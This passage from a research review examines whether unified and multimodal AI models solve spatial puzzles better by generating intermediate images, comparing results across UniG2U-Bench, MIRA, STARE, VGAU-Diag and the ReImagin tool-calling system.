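direct gain = accuracy(unified model, direct) − accuracy(base model)

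generate-then-answer gain = accuracy(unified model, generate-then-answer) − accuracy(base model)

The second formula mixes the effect of drawing with the effect of training, because a unified model is trained differently from its base and may be better or worse before it draws anything. Wen and colleagues also give a definition that isolates the effect of drawing by subtracting the unified model's own direct accuracy. OmniGen2's base model scored 34.45%, while the unified model scored 31.99% in direct mode and 31.87% after drawing. The second formula gives a loss of 2.58 points, but only 0.12 points of that come from drawing.

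Most of the losses already appear in direct mode. Of the 17 unified models with a direct score in the main results, 13 did worse than their base, by up to 7.8 points. Wen and colleagues blame a conflict between learning to generate images and learning to understand them. Some unified models leave their base model's weights unchanged and so should score the same as the base in direct mode, but their scores differed from it by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Wen and colleagues attribute this to details such as numerical precision, image formats and software versions. A gap of a point or two between a unified model and its base may therefore not reflect a real difference in ability.

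These direct-mode losses are a further reason not to blame the pictures alone when Gemini 3's image version trails Gemini 3.

Seven models in the main results have scores in both modes. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy Wen and colleagues measured in direct mode, followed by the accuracy with generated images.

| Model | All questions | Mazes | Sliding puzzles | Multi-step spatial questions |
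|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 35.84 → 36.10% | 2.1 → 28.1% | 0.9 → 19.5% | 26 → 25% |
| OmniGen2 | 31.99 → 31.87% | 4.3 → 4.6% | 0.0 → 0.1% | 22 → 29% |
| MIO | 20.70 → 19.00% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 21 → 32% |
| OneCAT-3B | 31.15 → 28.80% | 8.4 → 7.4% | 11.2 → 3.1% | 32 → 39% |
| ILLUME+ | 29.54 → 27.13% | 6.9 → 12.9% | 4.0 → 0.0% | 28 → 29% |
| Show-o2 | 31.59 → 26.59% | 14.2 → 17.8% | 13.7 → 18.3% | 27 → 30% |
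| Ovis-U1 | 32.15 → 24.19% | 13.4 → 0.3% | 33.4 → 0.7% | 12 → 27% |

Drawing lowered overall accuracy for six of the seven models, by up to eight points, and raised it for BAGEL by a quarter of a point. Models that had never learned to edit an existing image did even worse when they had to draw, and one of them, X-Omni, lost 11 points.

Wen and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that drawing brings consistent gains in mazes, sliding puzzles and multi-step spatial questions. BAGEL improved greatly on mazes and sliding puzzles, but Ovis-U1, which had the best direct score on sliding puzzles, fell to almost zero when it drew. Across the seven models, sliding-puzzle scores rose for three and fell for three.

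The pattern is more regular on the multi-step spatial questions, where six of the seven models improve. Each question has four answer options, so guessing gives about 25%. Ovis-U1 rises from 12% to 27%, which is about the level of guessing, and most of the other scores are not far above that level.

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they showed the intended step. The accuracy of the images does not explain all of the gains from drawing. Show-o2's images for puzzles and games averaged 1.06, close to the minimum, but its scores on mazes and sliding puzzles went up when it drew. Those images can hardly have given the model much information about the state of the puzzle. Nearly every model got its highest grades for images on perception questions, such as recognising a shape hidden in a scene, but drawing did not help there because the input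 image already shows what the model needs.

### ROVER, RealUnify and Uni-MMMU

Three earlier benchmarks, each with a few hundred questions, also test whether generating an image helps a model understand one. As Wen and colleagues describe them, they differ in what they check:

- ROVER has 404 questions in six subtasks on which a model produces a visual rationale and then answers in words. It does not pair unified models with their base models.
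- RealUnify has 400 questions in four subtasks. It compares answering directly with a stepwise procedure, to find out whether a failure comes from a missing skill or from combining skills.
- Uni-MMMU has 524 questions in four subtasks: choosing a jigsaw piece, solving a maze, solving a sliding puzzle and working out a geometry problem. It scores both the written answer and the intermediate images.

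Wen and colleagues took their maze and sliding puzzles from Uni-MMMU, so the table above also compares models with and without their own images on two Uni-MMMU tasks.

In September 2026, Diao, Wang and colleagues reported newer scores on two of these benchmarks in *SenseNova-U1.5*. The model averaged 56.3% on RealUnify, against 47.5% for its predecessor and 35.8% for BAGEL. Most of the improvement over the predecessor came from mental tracking, which rose from 63% to 84%. On Uni-MMMU it averaged 29.6%, below its predecessor's 35.0%. It chose the right one of two jigsaw pieces 86% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but it solved only 17.3% of the mazes and none of the sliding puzzles.

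Diao and colleagues conclude that the model can use image generation as an intermediate representation for reasoning. Their comparison does not test this, because it does not include SenseNova-U1.5 answering the same questions without drawing. The model may score higher on RealUnify because its pictures help, or because it has become better at reading images and reasoning about them.

### Why the results disagree

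Drawing seems to clearly help BAGEL on mazes and sliding puzzles, but no model gained from it on Zeller and colleagues' parking lot test. Three differences between the tests probably explain most of this contrast.

The biggest difference is in the condition without pictures. In MentisOculi, the text-only models run at their highest reasoning setting and reason at length before they answer. In UniG2U-Bench's direct mode, the model gives its final answer in one pass. With pictures, BAGEL decides on one move at a time, but without them it has to produce the whole route at once. Some or all of BAGEL's gain from pictures could therefore come from working step by step, which it could also do in words. Show-o2's gains with almost worthless images also suggest this. A condition with written steps and no pictures would settle the matter, but Wen and colleagues did not include one.

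The 28.1% maze score in Uni-MMMU must include some partial credit, because the test has 100 mazes and the percentage solved would be a whole number. Its scoring rules measure both whole sequences of moves and individual steps. Diao and colleagues counted only complete solutions, and BAGEL solved none of the mazes and 1.2% of the sliding puzzles. Partial credit can show that a model has got better at choosing a next step, even if it never reaches the goal. MentisOculi gives no partial credit, since a list of moves counts only if the red car gets out.

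The puzzles differ as well. The Uni-MMMU maze consists of black and white squares and a blue dot, and only the dot moves from one image to the next. The sliding puzzle is a three-by-three grid of plain coloured tiles. Both are much easier to draw correctly than six tilted cars that slide until they touch something. They are also easy to describe in text, which makes the lack of a text condition more of a problem. Being easy to draw does not guarantee a gain, though, since Ovis-U1 lost nearly all its accuracy on the same two puzzles.

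### When text reasoning is a low bar

Comparing pictures with written reasoning has a weakness of its own, because written reasoning can make a model worse at spatial questions. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, ran seventeen models on thirteen sets of multiple-choice questions about space, such as which object is closer or how a scene looks from another side. They used a plain prompt and a prompt that told the model to write out its thinking first. By their count, the second prompt lowered accuracy by 3% on average. These are the averages over the thirteen sets for the models without special reasoning training:

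| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52% | 55.95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81% | 42.23% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 38.33% | 37.18% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35% | 62.26% |
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.56% |

Training a model to reason did not remove the problem. Eight of the seventeen models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step about images. Seven of them scored below the original model with its plain prompt, and the eighth scored 0.6 points above it. Six of the eight did slightly better when the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

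To find out what goes wrong, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the correct answer, "Cannot determine from the image", as an option. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time with the plain prompt and 43% of the time with the step-by-step prompt. GThinker, one of the reasoning models, chose it less than 6% of the time. Another, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It described the cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image, gave coordinates, and answered that the cave was below the trees. Writing at length seems to make these models more likely to invent plausible details, which later steps then build on.

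The effect is weaker in OpenAI's models. GPT-5 lost 0.65 points with step-by-step prompting and GPT-5-nano lost 1.23, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gained half a point or less. Kancheti and colleagues note that these models wrote much shorter reasoning. GPT-5-mini used about 350 characters per question, compared with about 3,600 for the openly available Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They suspect that models invent less when they write less, but they did not test this by varying the length within a single model.

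A method that uses visual thoughts can therefore beat text-only reasoning without improving on a direct answer. If written steps lower a model's accuracy by three points and adding pictures raises it by three, the model is only as accurate as when it answers directly. A fair test needs to compare a direct answer, written steps, and written steps with pictures. UniG2U-Bench has no written-steps condition. MentisOculi has no direct-answer condition for the ready-made models, although the Latent Sketchpad control comes close to one for a fine-tuned model.

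The finding may apply only partly to multi-step puzzles. Most of the thirteen question sets ask about relations in a photograph, which a model can often judge without intermediate steps, so long written reasoning adds little. Planning moves in Rush Hour, a parking-lot puzzle, requires intermediate steps of some kind. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 matched people on the text version, so written steps can be enough to plan the moves when the starting positions are right.

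## What happens when the pictures are correct

If a model solves no more puzzles with its own pictures than in text, it may be drawing badly or making poor use of what it draws. Giving it correct pictures, called oracle images, rules out the first explanation, so any remaining failure is an interpretation error. Zeller and colleagues found that oracle images helped Gemini's image versions a great deal on Form Board and very little on the parking lot task.

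Two differences in accuracy are useful here:

accuracy with oracle images − accuracy in text = the most that better drawing could add

accuracy with oracle images − accuracy with the model's own pictures = what drawing errors cost

The first difference is an upper bound because an oracle image can contain information that the model could not have worked out. Pictures of every state along the solution show the model which moves to make. A picture of the board after a move the model chose does not show the next move. A copy of the input with gridlines and coordinates contains nothing about the solution and only makes positions easier to name. Experiments have used all three kinds of image, and the results depend heavily on the kind used.

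### MIRA and its hand-annotated pictures

*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIRA, a benchmark of 546 problems that people would tend to solve by sketching. Its 20 task types cover geometry, physics, spatial puzzles and what the paper calls causal transformations, such as rolling dice and turning gears. In one problem, the model is given a picture of a billiard table with an arrow for the ball's direction and must work out which pocket the ball will enter. In another, it is given a clock in a mirror and must work out what time it will be in three hours and five minutes. Graduate-level researchers wrote many of the problems by hand and generated others with scripts. Every problem comes with one or more annotated intermediate pictures, 936 in all.

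The models never draw anything. In the direct condition, they see the problem and give an answer. In the text condition, the prompt tells them to reason step by step first. In the third condition, they also receive the annotated pictures in order, with an instruction to continue the reasoning from them. These are the averages for 15 proprietary models:

| Domain | Direct | Text reasoning | With annotated pictures |
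|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 12.1% | 12.4% | 15.7% |
| Physics | 20.6% | 20.7% | 40.0% |
| Puzzles | 9.5% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Causal transformations | 15.1% | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| All problems | 13.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average relative gain of 33.7% across all the models, including the openly available ones. Average accuracy rose about four percentage points, from 12.2% to 16.3%. Accuracy nearly doubled on physics and rose by one point on puzzles.

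The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* breaks the scores down by task and adds newer models. For GPT-5.2, the effect of the pictures ranges from decisive to nothing:

| Task | Direct | Text reasoning | With annotated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 23.8% | 9.5% | 100.0% |
| Rolling a die, number on top | 26.9% | 34.6% | 100.0% |
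| Choosing the two shapes that overlap most | 40.0% | 43.3% | 96.7% |
| Clock in a mirror | 23.3% | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Patterns on an unfolded cube | 19.2% | 23.1% | 65.4% |
| Points inside two overlapping outlines | 46.7% | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| Folding a paper airplane | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Counting stacked cubes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tiling a square and locating marks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

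The billiards gain is the easiest to explain. If the annotated picture traces the ball's path, the model only has to see where the line ends. To draw that path on its own, it would first have to solve the problem by working out every bounce. GPT-5.2's 100% score therefore shows that it can read such a drawing, but not that it would benefit from making one. On the tiling task, all 24 models scored zero in all three conditions, so a correct picture alone was not enough.

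Zhou and colleagues also tested whether better written instructions could help as much as the pictures. They wrote a step-by-step procedure for each task. The one for the mirrored clock explains how to reflect the angles of the hands and convert them back to a time. These procedures raised the proprietary models' average by 1.4 points over the generic prompt, while the pictures raised it by 4.7 points. A written description of each clock's intermediate result would have been a closer comparison, because the annotated pictures show that result, whereas the procedure is the same for every clock.

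The paper's main worked example is the task with two overlapping outlines. Given an image with ten blue and ten green points, the model has to count the red points that lie inside the outlines of both groups. GPT-5 failed to construct the outlines in words, but it counted correctly when the picture had them drawn in. This example is not typical, though. Over the 30 or so problems of this type, the pictures raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 16.7% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. GPT-5.2 did worse with the pictures than when it answered directly.

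### STARE and pictures of every step but the last

In MIRA it is hard to tell how much of the answer each picture gives away. Li, Bigverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding Spatial Cognition*, controlled this more closely. (They are not the team behind Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought.) Their benchmark, STARE, has about 4,000 questions. For four of its task families, a program can render every step:

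- applying two-dimensional transformations to a shape, such as rotating it and then enlarging it
- doing the same with a solid object
- deciding whether a flat net of six squares folds into a cube
- deciding whether a set of tangram pieces exactly fills a grid

In one condition, the model receives the question, with or without a written list of the steps. In the other, it also receives a picture of the state after each step except the last.

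The table gives scores without and with these pictures. The two transformation tasks have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Cube nets and tangrams are yes-or-no questions scored with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Random answers to these score about 50.

| Solver | 2D shapes | 3D objects | Cube nets | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 → 82.7 | 65.5 → 68.4 | 50.3 → 52.2 | 52.5 → 51.5 |
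| o1 | 81.8 → 87.7 | 67.9 → 71.6 | 51.3 → 53.4 | 55.3 → 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 71.4 | 51.5 → 57.8 | 52.3 → 51.6 | 59.0 → 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.6 → 62.8 | 49.5 → 56.1 | 48.3 → 50.7 | 39.8 → 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.2 → 48.5 | 43.0 → 49.1 | 35.2 → 53.4 | 61.2 → 56.9 |
| Two undergraduates | 95.0 → 97.0 | 96.0 → 97.5 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 87.5 → 94.0 |

All of these models scored higher on the transformations with correct pictures. On cube nets and tangrams, some scores rose and others fell, and most stayed close to chance. The two students were already accurate, and the pictures mainly saved them time, 9.4 seconds per cube net and 11.8 seconds per tangram. In her 2026 presentation of *Unfolding Spatial Cognition*, Li pointed out that pictures help people most on the hard tasks and models most on the easy ones.

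A smaller test shows why GPT-4o got so little from the cube-net pictures. It named the colours of the faces perfectly and was 94.1% accurate at identifying which faces touch, but only 57.4% accurate at judging whether a given face had been folded up yet. So it could not reliably tell one stage of folding from the next. When Li and colleagues showed it the finished result instead, its score rose to 100%. It seems to recognise a complete cube much more easily than it follows a half-folded one.

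The tangram scores are harder to interpret because the condition without pictures combines questions with and without written steps. GPT-4o scored 62.4 on the question alone, 34.7 with written steps, and 51.5 with written steps and pictures. The pictures offset some of the harm from the written steps, but the model did best with neither. Even that score may reflect little spatial reasoning, since comparing the total area of the pieces with the area of the grid gives the right answer about 75% of the time.

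GPT-5, a newer model, used the same pictures better, but only under some test conditions. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), the pictures improved its accuracy on all four task families under a standardized prompt and scoring method. Under STARE's official set-up, they improved its accuracy on cube nets and tangrams but lowered it on the two transformation tasks. Most of the other models used the pictures poorly even under the standardized method.

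### A grid against a sequence of moves

Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, VGAU-Diag, to compare different kinds of correct picture on the same puzzles. It has six families of 100 puzzles each, divided into three levels by the number of steps in the solution:

| Family | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Go from start to goal on a 10 × 10 grid | 1–6 | 7–17 | 18–30 |
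| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target | 1–8 | 10–16 | 20–39 |
| Path | List the letters that a route passes | 2–5 | 8–14 | 18–25 |
| Onet | Clear a board by removing matching pairs of fruit | 4–6 | 7–10 | 12–16 |
| Parking | Slide cars on an 8 × 8 grid to free the red one | 1–5 | 8–16 | 18–34 |
| Klotski | Slide blocks to bring a large one to its goal | 1–4 | 6–10 | 15–20 |

Many earlier benchmarks use multiple choice, where weak models can score by guessing. Here the model must write a complete solution, and a program replays the moves on the true board (for Path, it checks the list of letters). For the four puzzles with moves on a board, the main score counts only the shortest possible solutions.

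Zhu and colleagues test text reasoning and three conditions with correct pictures. In the step-by-step condition, the model names one move, a program draws the resulting board, and the model names the next move. These pictures show the results of the model's own choices, while the oracle images in MentisOculi show the solution. In the grid condition, the model gets a single image before it starts to reason, a copy of the puzzle with red lines between the cells and a coordinate such as (3,7) in each cell. The last condition combines the two by adding the grid and coordinates to every step picture.

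On hard mazes, the four proprietary models scored as follows:

| Model | Text reasoning | Correct step pictures | One correct grid | Step pictures with grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 28% | 20% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0% | 82% | 22% |

With the grid, Qwen3.6-Plus went from solving no hard mazes to solving nearly all of them. The grid contains no information about the route, so the model must already have been able to find a path of up to 30 moves once it knew which cells were walls, but it could not identify the walls from the plain image. This matches what Zeller and colleagues found when they gave models the parking lot as text. GPT-5.4 already solved most hard mazes and gained nothing from the grid on them, but on hard Sokoban puzzles the grid raised its success rate from 2% to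 58%.

On the hard levels, most models did worse with correct step pictures than with text reasoning. The pictures helped on some easy puzzles, where Doubao went from 35% to 95% on parking and Gemini from 60% to 90% on Sokoban. On hard mazes, all four models did worse with step pictures than with the single grid, even when the step pictures included the grid. A picture that made the scene easier to read helped, but adding pictures that simulated the moves gave no further benefit.

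The step-by-step protocol also changes how the model reasons, so this result does not quite show that simulating moves in pictures is useless. The text prompt calls for a brief explanation and then the whole route, so the model can look ahead and correct itself before it answers. The maze prompt for step-by-step drawing forbids explanations. One illegal move ends the attempt, and the model cannot recover moves used on a detour. A model with a 95% chance of getting each move right would complete a 24-move route only 29% of the time. A model that could write freely between correct pictures and backtrack from dead ends might do better.

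The grid's measured benefit also depends on the scoring. On medium parking puzzles, Qwen3.6-Plus found the shortest solution 16.6% of the time in text and 90% with the grid. If any working solution counts, its success rate in text rises to 73.3%, and the gain from the grid shrinks from 73 points to 17. Zhu and colleagues also limited every answer to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some long written reasoning and made text look weaker.

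A grid of coordinates suits these puzzles unusually well. Every board consists of square cells, so the labels let the model treat the picture as text. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are static and two-dimensional. A grid would not determine the positions of tilted cars that slide until they touch something, and it would help little with a half-folded sheet of paper. Even within VGAU-Diag, the grid did almost nothing for hard Klotski, where no model scored above 2% in any condition.

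### Unified models with a correct grid

Most of the open unified models could not use the grid. MammothModa2, OmniGen2 and LLaDA2.0-Uni stayed at or near zero on almost everything. BAGEL rose from 0% to 40% on easy Onet puzzles and from 5% to 15% on easy mazes, but solved no medium or hard puzzles. LongCat-Next was the exception, rising from 10% to 60% on easy mazes.

From these results, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is understanding images rather than generating them. As support, they compare how eight open models scored with grids they drew themselves and with the correct grids. On the easy puzzles, the models scored lower with their own grids in only 12 of 48 comparisons (eight models, six families).

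In 28 of the other 36 pairs, both scores were zero. Better drawing would not have helped those models, which fits the conclusion. But in 12 of the 19 cases where a model could solve any puzzles with the correct grid, it scored lower with its own. LongCat-Next dropped from 60% to 5% on Onet, and BAGEL from 40% to 0%. Poor understanding hides the effect of drawing errors in the weakest models, and the errors start to matter once a model can read a good picture.

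Google's Nano Banana 2, the strongest image generator in the comparison, did benefit from its own drawings. These are its scores on easy puzzles:

| Family | Text reasoning | Own grid | Correct grid | Own step pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 35% | 55% | 85% | 10% |
| Sokoban | 20% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Path | 25% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Onet | 35% | 70% | 100% | 15% |
| Parking | 10% | 40% | 70% | 10% |
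| Klotski | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5% |

Scores change in steps of five points, which implies about 20 easy puzzles per family, so the gain on Sokoban is a single puzzle. The fact that scores rose in all six families is better evidence than any one of the numbers. The gain also came from self-generated imagery, since the model produced a helper image from the input alone and reasoned better with it. Drawing each move did not have this effect.

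### Replacing the pictures with noise

If a picture helps because of what it shows, replacing it with a worse one should lower accuracy. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave six Qwen models of increasing size a range of helper images. The models did not draw their own images in this test. The helper images included random noise, images from a different maze, and grids drawn by three image generators (Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit and Nano Banana 2). The table gives the results on easy mazes.

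| Helper image | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text reasoning) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| From a different maze | 3.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.0% | 3.3% | 18.3% | 26.6% | 31.6% | 58.3% |
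| Nano Banana 2 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Correct grid | 0.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Zhu and colleagues describe three stages as the images improve. Noise contains nothing relevant and interferes with reasoning. A plausible but wrong image is often worse, because the model relies on it. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, lost 10 points with noise and 55 with an image of the wrong maze. Only accurate images help, so better drawing can lower a model's accuracy before raising it.

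These figures also give a rough estimate of the break-even share, for which the earlier example used invented numbers. If images from a different maze stand in for unfaithful drawings, Qwen3.6-Plus must draw about 65% of its grids correctly before drawing improves its accuracy: (70 − 15) / (100 − 15). The 9B model needs only about 24%, because it has much less accuracy to lose. The 0.8B model solved nothing even with a perfect grid, so no generator could help it.

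The order of the stages is less regular on other puzzles. On Sokoban, the 27B model scored 20.0% with noise and 31.6% with mismatched images, and on parking, noise apparently raised Qwen3.6-Plus from 70.0% to 88.3%. Noise contains no information about the cars, so a gain that large suggests that scores on 20 puzzles can vary a lot for other reasons. Correct grids helped more consistently, and with them all the models from 4B upward beat their text scores by at least 25 points on mazes, Sokoban and parking.

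The results might differ for models whose answer is itself an image. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) removed the intermediate image or corrupted it with noise before the next generation step. Both changes made the final output worse, and removing the image hurt it most. By contrast, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models largely bypass their latent visual tokens.

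### The step-count leak

Replacing the step-by-step pictures did not have the same effect. On easy mazes, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 61.6% when every step picture was noise and 50.0% when every one was correct. If the content of the pictures mattered, the model should have scored higher with the correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues traced the unexpected success with noise to the protocol. The program looked up the length of the shortest solution and ran the model for exactly that many rounds, with one move and one picture in each. The model never had to decide when to stop, and its answer automatically had the right length. In the corrected version, the model estimates after each round how many steps remain and stops when the estimate is zero.

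Correcting the pictures eliminated nearly all the gains. Show-o2 had scored 56.6% on easy parking puzzles with its own step pictures, compared with 0% in text, and it fell to 0%. LLaDA2.0-Uni fell from 40.0% to 0%. Only two of the 48 scores for the eight open unified models remained above zero, each equal to one puzzle in twenty.

In Parking, knowing the number of moves can be enough to solve a puzzle without looking at the board. The red car's exit is always to its right, and each move slides one car by one cell. If no other car is in the way, the solution is to move the red car right a certain number of times. A model that only repeats this command will solve such a puzzle if someone else decides when to stop. This would explain how Show-o2 could do so well on Parking and still solve no Onet or Klotski puzzle.

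The leaked step count may also have affected the earlier evaluations from which Zhu and colleagues took the protocol, including Uni-MMMU and UniG2U-Bench. It may explain part of BAGEL's gain from drawing on the UniG2U-Bench mazes. Zhu and colleagues' step-by-step oracle condition follows the same protocol and so probably has the same advantage, which makes GPT-5.4's fall from 74% to 0% on hard mazes more striking.

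The corrected protocol may be too strict. Estimating the number of remaining steps is a separate skill, and a model that makes every move correctly but stops one step early now fails. The drop to zero shows that the original gains depended on the supplied step count, but it doesn't show that the models chose their moves badly.

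## Language models that call a separate image generator

A language model that reasons well can request an image from a separate generator and then look at the result. Pairing the best available reasoner with the best available generator is appealing because most of the open unified models in Zhu and colleagues' tests were weak at drawing, reading or both.

### From a drawing request to a picture

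The language model receives the question, the input images and a description of its tools. It writes a short passage of reasoning and then a drawing request, usually as a line of code. A program outside the model passes the request to the generator, which may be a neural network or ordinary plotting software. The generated image enters the context, and the language model either writes another request or answers.

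In *Reasoning with Image Generation*, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues describe ReImagin, a system of this kind. In one example, the language model is given a picture of toy vehicles seen from above and must name the shape of the brown object that a large brown aeroplane would hit if it moved forward. Several objects lie in roughly that direction. The model has the image generator draw an arrow from the aeroplane's nose. The arrow in the new picture ends at a brown object, which the model checks against the original scene and identifies as a minivan.

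A separate generator receives only the request and any attached images, so it lacks anything the language model worked out but didn't include in the request. BAGEL's developers rejected an external generator for much the same reason. *ToolArtist* (2026) describes a unified model that uses outside tools to search for facts and reference images but writes the caption and generates the image tokens itself.

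The image generator is trained separately, so it may have learned things the language model has not, such as how a room photographed from the door would look from the ceiling. Its images still add no new facts about that particular room. Experimenters can also swap or disable the generator without changing the rest of the system, which is hard to do with a unified model.

### Drawing with code and fixed tools

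Early systems drew mostly with code. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon and colleagues found problems on which GPT-4o scored 0% with chain-of-thought and up to 92% when it could draw an image and then look at it. In *Visual Sketchpad*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) had language models alternate between planning, writing a Python program and viewing the resulting image. The program could add a line to a geometry diagram or draw a network from a table of its connections. For photographs, it could call specialist vision models that outline objects or estimate depth.

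GPT-4o improved on all seven mathematical tasks. Its accuracy at finding the largest possible flow through a network rose from 25.0% to 66.3%. GPT-4 Turbo improved on six tasks, but its accuracy at deciding whether a function is even or odd fell by nine points.

Plotting software draws exactly what the code specifies, so it avoids most generation errors if the code starts from exact data. For geometry problems, Hu and colleagues supplied the code for the original diagram. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) used Visual Sketchpad instead of an image generator because generators were still poor at fine detail. But a fixed set of tools cannot show what is behind an object or redraw a room from above.

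Models have since become much better at drawing with code. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), an agent with no image generator reached 83.0% structural fidelity from code alone and 85.6% when it could look at its intermediate images. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, found that text-output models from the second half of 2026 make good posters and diagrams this way, and that the results are easier to edit. Both findings concern the quality of the drawings, not whether drawing helps a model solve a puzzle.

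### Six tasks with one generator

ReImagin keeps the Python environment, with simple operations such as cropping, and adds a general image generator that takes requests in ordinary language. Singhi and colleagues mainly used Google's Nano Banana Pro as the generator. They tested three language models on six tasks, each requiring a different picture. The task with a missing puzzle piece has 26 problems, and the others have 100 to 124. The table shows averages over three runs, first for the language model with no tools and then for ReImagin.

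| Task | Picture requested | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing paths between numbers and letters | Dashed lines made solid | 70.7 → 91.0% | 47.3 → 71.0% | 35.7 → 76.0% |
| Questions about a room seen in two photographs | Map of the room from above | 49.0 → 59.0% | 36.0 → 43.7% | 42.0 → 48.0% |
| Predicting a collision | Line along the object's path | 60.3 → 69.7% | 44.7 → 54.0% | 51.7 → 61.3% |
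| Choosing a missing puzzle piece | Shape of the gap | 37.2 → 42.3% | 29.5 → 44.9% | 34.6 → 46.2% |
| Judging which point is closer | Depth map | 91.7 → 94.6% | 83.9 → 89.0% | 85.5 → 90.1% |
| Counting partly hidden objects (error, lower is better) | Covering removed | 8.9 → 7.1 | 12.5 → 7.9 | 12.1 → 6.4 |

ReImagin does better in all 18 comparisons, but the generator is only one of the differences. ReImagin also has code, several turns and a prompt with worked examples.

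To separate these effects, Singhi and colleagues replaced the generator with a function that returns the input image unchanged. The language model still wrote its requests, and the prompt, code and other tools stayed the same. In another test, they kept the generator but removed the worked examples, which show the model what kind of picture to request. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

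| Task | No tools | Generator disabled | Generator, no worked examples | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracing | 70.7% | 77.5% | 72.8% | 91.0% |
| Two-view questions | 49.0% | 54.5% | 49.3% | 59.0% |
| Collision | 60.3% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 69.7% |
| Puzzle piece | 37.2% | 36.5% | not reported | 42.3% |
| Depth | 91.7% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 94.6% |
| Counting (error) | 8.9 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

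Disabling the generator lowered scores on every task, so the pictures contributed. They account for 13.5 of the 20.3 points gained on path tracing and about half of the gain on collisions and two-view questions. The rest came from the code and the prompt. On the puzzle-piece task, the 5.8-point difference is one or two problems out of 26.

Gemini's scores also depended on the generator. On path tracing, Gemini scored 76.0% with Qwen-Image-Edit, an openly available model, about the same as with the generator disabled. With FLUX.2, another open model, it scored 87.0%. On depth, however, it scored 89.1% with FLUX.2, lower than with no tools.

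### Knowing what to draw

Without the worked examples, Gemini lost nearly all its gains even though it still had the generator. It scored only two points higher on path tracing than it did with no tools, and its counting error was worse. The people who wrote the examples had already worked out, for instance, that solid lines are easier to follow than dashed ones. Much of the full system's advantage therefore depends on human knowledge of which picture would help.

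Singhi and colleagues also tried to find such strategies automatically. A language model proposed prompts, tested them on problems with known answers, and revised them based on the successes and failures. The search cost about $214 per task. The resulting prompts brought Gemini to 87.3% on path tracing and 56.7% on two-view questions, fairly close to its scores with the hand-written prompts. Several of the strategies, such as drawing an arrow from the front of the moving object, were also similar to the hand-written ones.

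Which picture is most useful depends partly on what the generator can draw reliably. For path tracing, the search produced a prompt that asked for solid lines in different colours. This should make the paths even easier to tell apart, but Nano Banana Pro often got the colours wrong, and accuracy was slightly lower than with plain solid lines.

Strategies found with Gemini carried over only partly to Qwen3.5-27B. They raised its path-tracing accuracy from 42.3% to 55.9%, compared with 76.0% for the human-written strategy.

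### Ten pictures or twenty answers

For two-view questions, the generator has to combine two photographs into a map, and the same request can produce quite different maps. Singhi and colleagues had it draw ten candidates each time and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the most faithful. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 53.3% with a single candidate to 59.0%, and Qwen's from 41.7% to 48.0%. On the other five tasks, repeated requests gave nearly identical pictures, so choosing among them could make little difference.

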